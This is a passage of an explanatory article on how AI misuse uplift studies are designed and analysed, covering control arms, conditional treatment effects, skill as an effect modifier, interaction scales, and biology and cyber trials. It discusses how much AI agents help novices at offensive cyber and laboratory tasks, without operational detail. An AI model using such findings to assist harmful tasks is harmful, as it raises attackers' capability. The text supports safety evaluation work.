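# How AI misuse uplift varies with the skill of the user

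## What a misuse uplift study measures

Misuse uplift is how much access to an AI model changes a person's performance on a harmful task, compared with what the same person could do using a stated alternative, usually an internet search. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they use proxy tasks that require similar abilities, such as ordinary laboratory procedures, test questions, cybersecurity challenges and plans that are not carried out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the large AI developers' pledges to monitor uplift. OpenAI pledged to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Google made a similar promise about high-impact cyberattacks.

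Uplift is counterfactual, so measuring it requires knowing how people do without the model as well as with it. A correct answer from the model adds nothing for a user who would have found it anyway or who cannot act on it.

### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

A benchmark scores a model by itself on a fixed set of questions. By early 2025 such scores looked alarming in biology. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. Benchmarks don't measure whether a beginner can turn such knowledge into laboratory work, which the research group Active Site tested that summer with 153 novices over eight weeks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of participants with large language models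 (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

A misuse uplift study measures a user's gain from a model, which is the user's score with the model minus their score without it. A benchmark that tests the model alone provides neither score. The assisted score depends on the user as well as the model, because the user has to think of the right question, notice wrong answers and do any physical work. In the Active Site trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and participants with model access requested the right ones about as often as those without it. The user also affects the result in tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that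 novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on hard biology questions as novices with only the internet, but that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

In red-teaming, human testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises stop once the harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have done anything with it. They also object that testers rarely check what a motivated person could have managed with an ordinary web search.

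The gap between a model's score and what users achieve with it can also close. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research institute RAND in which hardly anyone completed the harder challenges, with or without 2025 chatbots. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an agent that runs commands by itself, later solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, using models from April 2026 and prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge. When a model can do the whole job, its score alone comes close to what a novice could achieve with it, at least for work done on a computer against a target with no active defenders. This is a good reason to add the condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend,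 in which the AI works alone, because it shows whether an assisted score reflects real collaboration or a person passing on the model's output.

### Two possible results, only one of them seen

When a task is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, each participant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result this person would have with access to the model, and Y(0) is the result the same person would have without it. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea of potential outcomes in 1923, and Donald Rubin later built it into a general theory of cause and effect. The effect of access on this person is Y(1) − Y(0), which is +1 for someone who succeeds only with the model, 0 for someone whose result is the same either way, and −1 for someone who succeeds only without it.

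Researchers can never observe both outcomes for the same participant. For someone who worked with the model, they can measure Y(1) but not Y(0). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

One way around this problem is to have the same person do the task twice. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this with part of their sample in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. One group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Expert reviewers scored both versions, and the researchers called the improvement "revisionist" uplift. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the second day of work. To measure "generative" uplift, the gain when people start from nothing, the researchers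 compared different people instead.

That is also how a randomised trial works. It gives up on the individual effect and goes after the mean over a population, the average treatment effect (ATE):

ATE = mean of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0)

The second equals sign makes the experiment possible because each term to its right involves only one of the two potential outcomes, so the terms can be estimated from different groups of people. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign LLM access, give both groups the same tasks, and subtract the success rate of the group without access from that of the group with it. In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 people succeeded with LLMs and 5 of 76 without, so the estimated ATE is about −1.4 percentage points.

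Random assignment matters because if participants chose their own arm, the keenest or most capable might all choose the AI, and their higher success rate would look like an effect of the model. Random assignment is unrelated to anyone's Y(1) or Y(0), so each arm is, apart from luck, a representative sample of the people recruited.

Subtracting the control arm's success rate from the chatbot arm's gives only the net change. If success rises from 2% to 6%, the model may have turned 4 people in every 100 from failures into successes, or it may have helped 6 succeed and caused the 2 who would have succeeded alone to fail. The data would be the same in both cases. Participants also know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations of it may account for part of any effect. Researchers can hide the assignment from the people who grade the results, as Hong and colleagues did, but they have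 no placebo to give the control arm.

### What the control arm may use

The control arm consists of participants randomly assigned to work without the model but with other resources. Hong and colleagues let control participants use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and read discussion forums but not post in them. They blocked LLMs on the devices and on the network, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. The LLM arm had the same resources plus the models. Zhang and colleagues also had to switch off the AI summaries that Google now shows above its search results, because control participants would otherwise have seen LLM output from their first search.

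Uplift studies differ in what they give the control group. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these studies. One said of the control condition that "it's always relative to something", and interviewees described control groups with basic search, alternative software or even human experts to consult.

Measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose that low-skilled users complete a task 1% of the time with library books, 2% with internet search, 5% with an older AI model that anyone can download, and 6% with a new model. The new model's uplift is then 5 percentage points over library books, 4 over internet search, and 1 over the older model. All three figures are correct. The 4-point figure measures what AI adds to the pre-AI internet, and the 1-point figure measures what this release adds when the older model is already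 available. A developer deciding on a launch may care more about the 1-point figure. But if developers compare each new model only with the previous one, each step can look harmless while the total uplift grows, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

Control participants can also reduce the measured uplift by using AI on their own. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety evaluations, that a control participant in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug, whereas one in an uplift study can open a commercial chatbot at home. If a quarter of the control arm did so and got the full benefit, its success rate would rise from 2% to 3%, and the measured uplift would fall from 4 points to 3. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

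The AI models being tested can also change during a study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model under study had begun to refuse more requests after an unannounced update, and Zhang and colleagues added a newly released model halfway through their data collection. An uplift figure therefore describes a particular model on a particular date, compared with a particular alternative.

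### An average over unlike people

A measured uplift also depends on who was recruited. Suppose low-skilled users go from 2% with search to 6% with the model, a gain of 4 points, while skilled users go from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 points. Two trials of the same model, each with 1,000 people per arm, would then measure different uplifts if they recruited different mixes of these users, even without chance variation.

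| Recruits in each arm | Successes without access | Successes with access | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 low-skilled, 100 skilled | 18 + 40 = 58 (5.8%) | 54 + 60 = 114 (11.4%) | 5.6 points |
| 500 low-skilled, 500 skilled | 10 + 200 = 210 (21%) | 30 + 300 = 330 (33%) | 12 points |

The average has more than doubled only because the mix of recruits changed. The model, the task and the effect on each kind of user are the same. If p is the low-skilled share of recruits, the average gain in points is 4p + 20(1 − p), or 20 − 16p, so each 0.1 increase in p lowers the average by 1.6 points.

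Neither average describes any group in the trial. An official who applies the 5.6-point figure to low-skilled attackers will overstate their gain by 40%, and one who applies it to skilled attackers will understate their gain by more than a factor of three. Random assignment doesn't prevent these errors, because it makes the two arms comparable with each other but doesn't make the recruits resemble the people officials are worried about. Researchers can address this by estimating the effect separately for people of similar skill, which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect.

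Marketing statisticians have worked for years on how an effect differs from person to person, and they also call this uplift. *Causal Inference and Uplift Modelling* (Gutierrez and Gérardy, 2017) defines uplift modelling as a set of techniques for modelling the incremental impact of a treatment on a customer outcome. For example, a shop that sends out vouchers wants to find the customers who will buy because of the voucher, and to save the postage on those who would have bought anyway. In AI safety, uplift means a gain in human capability from access to a model, and people usually quote it as one number for everybody.

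*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, lists both usages but recommends "treatment effect" instead, because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. The objection is fair, since the Active Site estimate for the full sequence was slightly negative. But "uplift" is still the common term, and here misuse uplift can be positive, zero or negative.

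### How researchers run these studies now

Much of this work is never published in a journal, so the best picture of ordinary practice comes from interviews with the people who do it. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 of these people and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025, about 16 separate studies. Nine of the studies were public, four were under review, and three will probably stay unpublished for proprietary or security reasons. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies. Seven of the 16 dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse, and the others covered topics such as software engineering and medicine. All but one were randomised trials with at least an AI arm and a control arm.

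Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, or 55 people per arm if split evenly between two arms. Only three studies had more than 1,000 participants. The interviews probably miss much of what happens inside companies, since only one interviewee worked at an AI developer and most of the others were at American universities and research institutes.

Hands-on laboratory studies have tended to be small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which some participants had ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others had only the internet, but there were too few participants for a statistically significant result. The Active Site trial is the exception, and it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR attributes the shortage of large trials more to a lack of people who can run them than to a lack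 of money, and adds that four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial.

Most of the studies used convenience samples, meaning the researchers took whoever they could recruit through partner organisations, social media and direct approaches. Misuse researchers have little choice, because real attackers do not volunteer for studies. Students and professionals stand in for them, with different motives and often different skills. Researchers label these recruits novices or non-experts, but the labels cover quite different people. Half of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues had ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, and 47 with scientific or technical training who could program in Python. For most of their domains, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant subject and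 excluded anyone with a degree in it. An average result from one of these groups applies to another only if AI access helps people equally at every skill level.

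## The effect for a given kind of user

The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average gain from access among people who share a characteristic. Statisticians write it as

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where X is a characteristic that researchers record for every participant, x is one value of it, E means the average, and the vertical bar means "among people with". If X is skill, τ(low) is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over low-skilled people. In the earlier example τ(low) was 4 percentage points and τ(skilled) was 20. The average treatment effect is the average of τ(x) over everyone in the trial.

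### How a trial can estimate it

Researchers can estimate τ(x) by applying the argument for the whole trial within each group. Let A be 1 for participants with access and 0 for those in the control arm, and let Y be the observed result.

1. τ(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x], because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages.
2. This equals E[Y(1) | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y(0) | A = 0, X = x]. Among people with the same x, chance alone decided who got access, so those who got it have the same Y(1) on average as the whole group, and those who didn't have the same Y(0).
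3. This in turn equals E[Y | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y | A = 0, X = x], because the observed result is Y(1) for someone with access and Y(0) for someone without.

The last line contains only observed results. For the low-skilled recruits in the earlier example, it gives 6% − 2% = 4 points.

Each step relies on an assumption that can fail. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) lists the usual assumptions, and *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) explains them in plainer terms.

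Step 3 needs a well-defined treatment, so that "access" means the same thing for everyone who has it. Vegetabile's example is that one 100 mg aspirin tablet should be equivalent to another. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues gave the LLM arm GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the treatment was access to whatever three companies offered over the trial's eight weeks. Paskov and colleagues consider such a change tolerable if it affects all participants equally. It is a bigger problem when researchers compare skill levels. If skilled participants finish most of their work before the better model arrives, the skilled and unskilled groups have in effect received different treatments, and the gap between their CATEs partly reflects the change in models.

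Step 3 also requires that one participant's access not affect other participants' results. If a control participant learns a trick from someone with a chatbot, their result is no longer Y(0). Hong and colleagues put the two arms in separate rooms, and Paskov's interviewees also suggested staggered schedules. If beginners copy their neighbours more than experts do, this copying will reduce measured uplift most for beginners.

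Finally, both arms must include people of type x. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so any estimate of τ for trained biologists from their trial would be an extrapolation. Chance can also leave one arm without any participants of a rare type. If only three people have some characteristic and a coin toss assigns each of them, there is a one in four chance that all three land in the same arm.

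### A group's effect is not a person's effect

Like the ATE, a CATE gives only the net change, which can hide many losses. The table shows two ways the skilled users in the earlier example could go from 40% to 60%.

| Type of person | Share if nobody loses | Share if as many as possible lose |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 40% | 0% |
| Succeeds only with the model | 20% | 60% |
| Succeeds only without it | 0% | 40% |
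| Fails either way | 40% | 0% |

The share who lose could be anything from 0 to 40%, and the share who gain is always 20 points higher. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) calls the share who lose the "treatment harm rate", and statisticians call its limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The upper limit is the success rate without the model or the failure rate with it, whichever is smaller. For the low-skilled users, it is only 2%. So the uncertainty about individuals is small for novices at hard tasks and large for people in the middle.

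Conditioning on more characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose half of the skilled group goes from 0% to 40% and the other half stays at 80%. Nobody in the first half can lose, and at most 20% of the second half can, so at most 10% of the whole group loses instead of 40%. Even so, an ordinary trial can rarely determine the exact share. According to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023), the probability that a treatment benefits someone is not identifiable, even in a randomised trial, without strong, untestable assumptions.

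This matters only for some misuse calculations. An official who wants the expected number of successful attackers can use the CATE alone, since 60% succeed with the model in either column. But if attackers can tell when the model is misleading them, and work without it in those cases, 60% could succeed in the first column and everybody could in the second.

A constant CATE can also hide large differences between people. Vegetabile simulates a population in which each person's effect is 1 + x + z, where researchers record x but not z. If people with more x tend to have less z, the two can cancel out on average. At a correlation of −1/3, the CATE, τ(x), is exactly 1 at every value of x, but about 36% of individual effects are negative. So even if a trial found the same uplift at every level of skill, the model might still help some people more than others.

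Vegetabile complains that many papers claim to estimate "individual treatment effects" when they estimate CATEs. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) defines an "Individual Conditional Average Treatment Effect" as τ(x) at one person's x. The formula has no term for that person's unrecorded traits, so two people with the same x get the same value.

### Skill as a marker and skill as a cause

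If AI access has a larger effect on skilled users than on low-skilled users, so that τ(skilled) is larger than τ(low), skill is a moderator. Epidemiologists call this effect modification. It doesn't imply that training a low-skilled person would raise that person's uplift. That is a stronger claim, called causal interaction, which concerns two interventions, one on access and one on skill. Bulbulia illustrates effect modification by asking whether attending weekly religious service affects people born in Australia and people born in Egypt differently, a comparison that doesn't involve changing where anyone was born.

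*Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* writes both claims in terms of potential outcomes. Adapted to uplift, effect modification means that

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | skill = high] ≠ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | skill = low]

which compares people who already have high skill with people who already have low skill. For causal interaction, let Y(1, high) be the result that a person would have with access if somebody had first raised that person's skill to a high level, and define the other combinations in the same way. The claim is then that

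E[Y(1, high) − Y(0, high)] ≠ E[Y(1, low) − Y(0, low)]

where both sides average over the same people.

A trial that randomises access can test for effect modification. It can't by itself establish causal interaction, because nobody assigned the skill. Skilled participants may also be more motivated, better at reasoning in general, or more used to chatbots, and any of these could be what raises their uplift. Suppose that access adds 20 points for people who are good at using AI and 5 points for everyone else, whatever their biology. If 80% of the skilled biologists and 20% of the beginners are good at using AI, then

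τ(skilled) = 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points

τ(low) = 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points

The trial would correctly show that uplift is 9 points higher among skilled biologists, but a biology course that didn't change people's AI literacy would not increase their uplift.

Effect modification is enough to forecast how much a model would help people who have biology degrees today, because the forecast doesn't depend on why their uplift is higher. Officials need a claim of causal interaction to forecast what happens when a group of beginners spends six months on training. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a 2026 review, explains that researchers who study effect modification should not adjust for other traits that link the modifier to the outcome, because these are part of the pattern they want to describe, whereas researchers who claim causal interaction have to deal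 with them. The review also suggests how often researchers confuse the two. Of 107 studies that examined race and ethnicity as effect modifiers, 23 described their approach only with terms such as "interaction" or "stratification".

The reason for a pattern matters when someone applies it to other people. If 60% of low-skilled attackers were good at using AI, compared with 20% of the trial's low-skilled recruits, the attackers' average uplift would be 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points, rather than the recruits' 8. The trial's figure for low-skilled people would be correct for its volunteers but much too low for the attackers.

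### Why x has to come before access

Step 2 of the derivation works because people with a given x in one arm are like people with the same x in the other. If access can change x, this is no longer true. Bulbulia gives the general rule that conditioning on a variable biases the estimate when the treatment affects that variable and the variable affects the outcome.

In the Active Site trial, participants had to practise measuring small volumes of liquid before they moved on to the main tasks. Their speed at this exercise could reflect the help they had as well as their bench skill, because they did it after random assignment, using whatever their arm allowed. The LLM arm took a median of about two days, compared with three for the control arm. Control participants who finished in two days were faster than most of their arm, so comparing them with LLM participants who took the same time would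 set unusually able controls against ordinary LLM users, and would probably underestimate the uplift.

Hong and colleagues also looked at whether people who used the models more did better. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the small chunks of text that LLMs process) over the study. Within the LLM arm, each additional standard deviation of tokens per session multiplied the odds of success at growing cells by 1.39, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73 (P = 0.34). The researchers planned this test only after they saw who was in which arm. They interpret the result as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship between access and results.

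That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The interval includes a near-tripling of the odds. The comparison also has no control participants, so it doesn't estimate uplift. It shows only how Y(1) differs between people who chose to use the models a lot and people who didn't, and people who are stuck may ask more questions. Suppose heavy use raises everyone's success rate by 10 points, from 40% to 50% for struggling participants and from 70% to 80% for capable ones. If 80% of heavy users and 20% of light users are struggling, heavy users succeed 56% of the time and light users 64%, so heavy use looks harmful even though it helps everyone. To learn what heavier use does, researchers would have to vary it themselves, for instance by randomly assigning different limits on use.

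Measuring a variable in both arms doesn't solve the problem. Hong and colleagues tested whether uplift varied with the number of YouTube searches, which they could count for everyone. But people with chatbots searched the internet less, so someone who made many searches despite having a chatbot may be a different kind of person from a control participant who made as many.

Limiting the analysis to regular attenders raises a similar problem. Among the 128 participants who came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the LLM arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded at the cell task (P = 0.025). Among all 153 participants, the figures were 68.8% and 55.3% (P = 0.059). Exactly 64 people in each arm met the attendance rule, but the two groups may still have differed. If frustration drove people out of one arm and busy schedules drove them out of the other, the remaining participants would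 no longer be comparable.

The obvious remedy is to measure x before assignment. Hong and colleagues gave their baseline surveys at the fifth session, after the LLM arm had started using the models. They gave their test of nonverbal reasoning at the end, and 127 people took it. The delay probably matters little for a question about past laboratory work, but it matters more for questions about how useful and easy to use people find LLMs, since a week with a chatbot could change the answer. The main worry with the reasoning test is that the people who remained to take it may differ from those who had left.

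Measuring skill before the task can also bias the results. In *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) explain that questions asked before a treatment can change how people respond to it. For example, a beginner might learn from a biology quiz which terms to look up. The paper compares measuring before treatment, measuring after, and choosing between the two at random, and estimates how much each kind of bias could change the estimated interaction. In an uplift study, researchers could ask factual questions at recruitment, days or weeks before the task, which should keep priming small.

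### Ranking teams by their results

In November 2025, the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box ran a contest called NeuroGrid, in which teams using AI agents and human-only teams had three days to attempt the same 36 challenges. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published in March 2026, reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate across all teams, 2.84 times in the top 25%, 2.3 times in the top 10% and 1.69 times in the top 5%. The company applies the labels "early career", "mid career" and "elite" to these tiers, and SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) presented the results as a breakdown by experience level.

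According to its note on methods, the company filtered both kinds of team "by overall ranking percentile", which appears to mean their place in the contest itself. The tiers therefore group teams by the outcome that AI was supposed to improve, not by experience.

Sorting by results can create such a pattern even where no real one exists. Suppose all teams in a contest are equally skilled and their scores differ only by luck. Half of the human teams solve 4 challenges and half solve 12. AI adds 12 to every team's total.

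| Teams compared | Human average | AI average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams | 8 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Top half of each side | 12 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Bottom half of each side | 4 | 16 | 4.0 |

The advantage seems to shrink among higher-ranked teams, even though they are no more skilled than the others. This happens because the advantage is measured as a ratio. The same 12 challenges are a smaller proportion of a higher score, and the higher scores here come from luck. In a real contest, AI can also change who finishes at the top. A beginner with a good agent might place in the top 5% of AI teams and would then be compared with expert humans.

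It's also unclear whether the company ranked AI and human teams separately or together. If it ranked them separately, the top 5% contains 6 of the 120 AI teams and about 48 of the 958 human teams, so the ratio of 1.69 depends on very few AI teams. If it used one combined ranking, all the teams in the top 5% would have similar totals, which would pull the ratio towards 1. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, so no AI could have solved more.

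Casual entrants may also have inflated the overall figure of 3.2. Only 441 of the 958 human teams solved anything, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams, and some of the other 517 human teams may have looked at a challenge or two and left. Such teams lower the human average in the overall comparison but are absent from the top tiers, so part of the drop from 3.2 to 1.69 may reflect how seriously teams took the contest.

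Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, but teams chose which side to enter, and the two sides differed in more than their tools. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), written by an entrant who came fifth on the AI side, describes an AI-only competition with a separate human-only version. 0ca calls the role "purely supervisory", which meant starting the agents, watching for when they stopped, and encouraging them to try something else. For teams like this, the contest compared agents with people, rather than people who have AI with similar people who lack it.

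Later data from Hack The Box suggest how much self-selection could matter. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers a 2026 contest in which teams could choose to bring agents. Only 54 teams had agent accounts, but they included 17 of the top 25. The company acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the stronger performance. If strong teams are quicker to adopt AI, comparing users with non-users will exaggerate what AI adds. Researchers could group teams by their results in earlier contests, a measure of skill that NeuroGrid could not have affected, but separating the effect of AI from the choice to use it would still require random assignment.

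### Choosing and measuring the characteristics

Domain skill is the obvious first trait to measure, but most studies measure something slightly different. Hong and colleagues surveyed participants' prior biology experience, scoring each of five laboratory tasks from 0 to 6 for a total out of 30. The average was 4.4 in the control arm and 5.0 in the LLM arm, and about half of those points came from pipetting. Such a survey records what people have done rather than how well they do it. A short practical test before assignment would measure competence more closely, but it would take longer and might teach participants something.

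AI literacy is harder to measure because it changes quickly. One of Paskov's interviewees thought that a complete newcomer to generative AI would show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Hong and colleagues measured attitudes to LLMs with 12 questions about usefulness and ease of use, but someone can find chatbots easy to use and still fail to notice a wrong answer. A more direct test would be to watch people use a chatbot on an unrelated problem before assignment. Researchers can instead try to reduce differences in AI literacy. Hong and colleagues gave everybody four hours of LLM training before randomisation, so their estimates apply to people with at least that much training.

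Studies often don't show how resources affect uplift because the researchers supply the resources. The Active Site participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials, so every CATE from that trial is for people who already have a laboratory. In cyber, money can buy better models. 0ca solved eight NeuroGrid challenges with a free model and ten more with frontier models, and blamed limited money and time for a cautious approach. A study could record what participants could afford or randomly assign them different budgets. Random assignment would allow a causal claim about how resources change uplift, but a study would have to randomly assign training to make the same kind of claim about skill.

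The time a user has available works in much the same way. The Active Site trial offered each participant 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in total), but an attacker might have far more or far less time. Researchers can ask participants beforehand how many hours a week they could spend on a project. They shouldn't use the hours participants actually spend during the trial, because people may finish sooner with a helpful model or give up with an unhelpful one.

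Splitting each of these four characteristics into just two levels gives 16 kinds of user. If the 153 Active Site participants were spread evenly across them, each group would have about five people per arm. Most trials can therefore look at only one or two characteristics, and the choice can change the apparent pattern. In another of Vegetabile's examples, each person's effect is 1 + x₁² − x₂² + z², where the traits are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The average effect is 1 + x₁² when people are grouped by x₁, so it rises as x₁ moves away from 0, but it is 3 − x₂² when they are grouped by x₂, so it falls as x₂ moves away from 0. Both are correct CATEs from the same trial, so researchers who choose the characteristic after seeing the results could report either trend. For a decision about a promise concerning novices, such as OpenAI's, domain skill is the characteristic to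 name in advance.

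## How model access and skill interact

In the running example, access adds 4 percentage points for low-skilled users and 20 for skilled ones. Researchers can estimate both figures with one regression:

Y = a + b·access + c·skill + d·access·skill

Access is 1 for participants with the model and 0 for those in the control arm. If skill is 1 for skilled participants and 0 for low-skilled ones, the four coefficients can be calculated directly from the four success rates.

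| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Success rate of low-skilled users without the model | 2% |
| b | Uplift of low-skilled users | 6 − 2 = 4 points |
| c | Skilled users' lead when nobody has the model | 40 − 2 = 38 points |
| d | Skilled users' uplift minus low-skilled users' uplift | 20 − 4 = 16 points |

The regression estimates τ(s), the uplift at a given level of skill, as b + d·skill, where the coefficient d is the interaction. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, write the interaction as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00. In an uplift study, the first digit is 1 for people with access and the second is 1 for skilled people, so d = 60 − 6 − 40 + 2 = 16. This can be regrouped as (60 − 6) − (40 − 2) = 54 − 38, so access widens the gap between skilled and low-skilled users from 38 points to 54. Labour economists often report results this way, as a gap that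 AI narrows or widens. If the gap narrows, d is negative.

The coefficient b is the effect of access on people whose skill score is 0, though it can be misread as the effect on everyone. Suppose the researchers had scored skill from 0 to 10, with the low-skilled recruits at 2 and the skilled ones at 7. Each extra point of skill would then go with 16/5 = 3.2 more percentage points of uplift, and b would be 4 − 2 × 3.2 = −2.4. A reader could take this to mean that the model made people worse, although both groups improved and nobody in the trial scored 0. Researchers can avoid this problem by subtracting the recruits' average skill score from each recruit's score. With equal numbers in the two groups, the average is 4.5 and b becomes 4 + 2.5 × 3.2 = 12 points, which is the average gain in a trial with that mix.

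### Who gains more depends on the scale

In the running example, skilled users gain more if gain is the difference between success rates with and without model access. If gain is the ratio of those rates, low-skilled users gain more, because their success rate triples while that of skilled users is multiplied by only 1.5. In the table, which adds two other common measures, "odds" means the success rate divided by the failure rate.

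| Measure | Low-skilled (2% to 6%) | Skilled (40% to 60%) | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 4 points | 20 points | Skilled |
| Risk ratio, counting successes | 3 | 1.5 | Low-skilled |
| Odds ratio | 3.13 | 2.25 | Low-skilled |
| Risk ratio, counting failures | 0.96 | 0.67 | Skilled |

The last row shows that access removes a third of skilled users' failures but only 4% of low-skilled users'. So even someone who prefers ratios has to choose between counting successes and counting failures, and here that choice reverses which group appears to gain more from access. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) note in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that the odds ratio doesn't have this problem, because swapping success and failure just gives its reciprocal.

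An analyst can choose a scale without noticing. The regression above works in percentage points, but many analysts use logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression has the same right-hand side but works in logarithms of the odds, so d becomes the logarithm of 2.25/3.13, or about −0.33. Two analysts with the same data could therefore correctly report interactions with opposite signs.

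VanderWeele and Knol show the same thing in old data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had worked with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Smoking added 0.84 percentage points to the risk without asbestos exposure and 3.83 points with it, but it multiplied the risk by 8.6 without exposure and by only 6.7 with it. They add that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. Skill and AI access probably both affect success at most tasks, so saying they "interact" means little without naming the scale.

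A reversal, where a treatment helps one group on average and harms another, is an interaction on any scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the two effects additive, and no transformation can do this for a reversal. They describe a British study of hormone replacement therapy and endometrial cancer. Among women of normal weight, those who had used one type of the therapy had a 54% higher risk than those who had never used it, while among obese women, those who had used it had a 33% lower risk. If a chatbot misled novices and helped experts, every measure in the table above would show a loss for novices and a gain for experts.

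### When to subtract and when to divide

The difference between success rates with and without a model is a better guide to the expected harm than their ratio. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The first group has the larger ratio, 2.5 against 2.25, but 100 doses would cure only three extra people there, compared with five in the second group.

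In the running example, giving 100 low-skilled attackers access to the model leads to 4 more successful attackers, while giving 100 skilled attackers access leads to 20 more. Assuming that each success does equal damage, low-skilled attackers would account for most of the additional harm only if they outnumbered skilled attackers by more than five to one.

Averaging the groups' differences, weighted by group size, also gives the correct overall difference. In the trial where 90% of recruits were low-skilled, the overall uplift was 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 points. Averaging the ratios the same way gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.85, but the success rate rose from 5.8% to 11.4%, a ratio of 1.97. To get the correct overall ratio, researchers have to weight each group by its share of the unaided successes, so they need to know the unaided success rates anyway.

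Ratios are more useful than differences for applying a result to people with a very different baseline success rate. Suppose real attackers succeed only 0.1% of the time without AI, because they lack the laboratory that the trial supplied. Adding the trial's 4 points would give them a 4.1% success rate with the model, 41 times their unaided rate. Tripling their rate would give 0.3%, which is more plausible. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) argues on theoretical grounds that risk differences vary more between groups than risk ratios and odds ratios do, and that ratios are therefore more likely to hold in other groups.

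Colnet and colleagues partly disagree. In their main example, a blood-pressure treatment multiplies the risk of stroke by 0.6 in both low-risk and higher-risk patients, although it prevents only 6 strokes per 1,000 people in the low-risk group and 80 in the higher-risk group. The ratio therefore carries over better between these groups than the risk difference does. But they show that researchers applying a risk difference to a new population generally need to adjust only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect, whereas for other measures they usually also have to adjust for everything that predicts the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, this advantage holds only at some baseline risks, since a 90% success rate cannot rise by 20 points. The scale that carries over best therefore depends on how the treatment works, which for uplift means how a model's abilities combine with a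 user's.

### Substitution

The simplest possibility is that the model supplies a fixed level of competence, which people use if it is better than their own. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, build their theory on this assumption. In their theory, a worker either does a task personally or hands it to the technology, whichever gives the better result. For a task that a user completes with probability s alone and the model completes with probability m,

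τ(s) = max(s, m) − s

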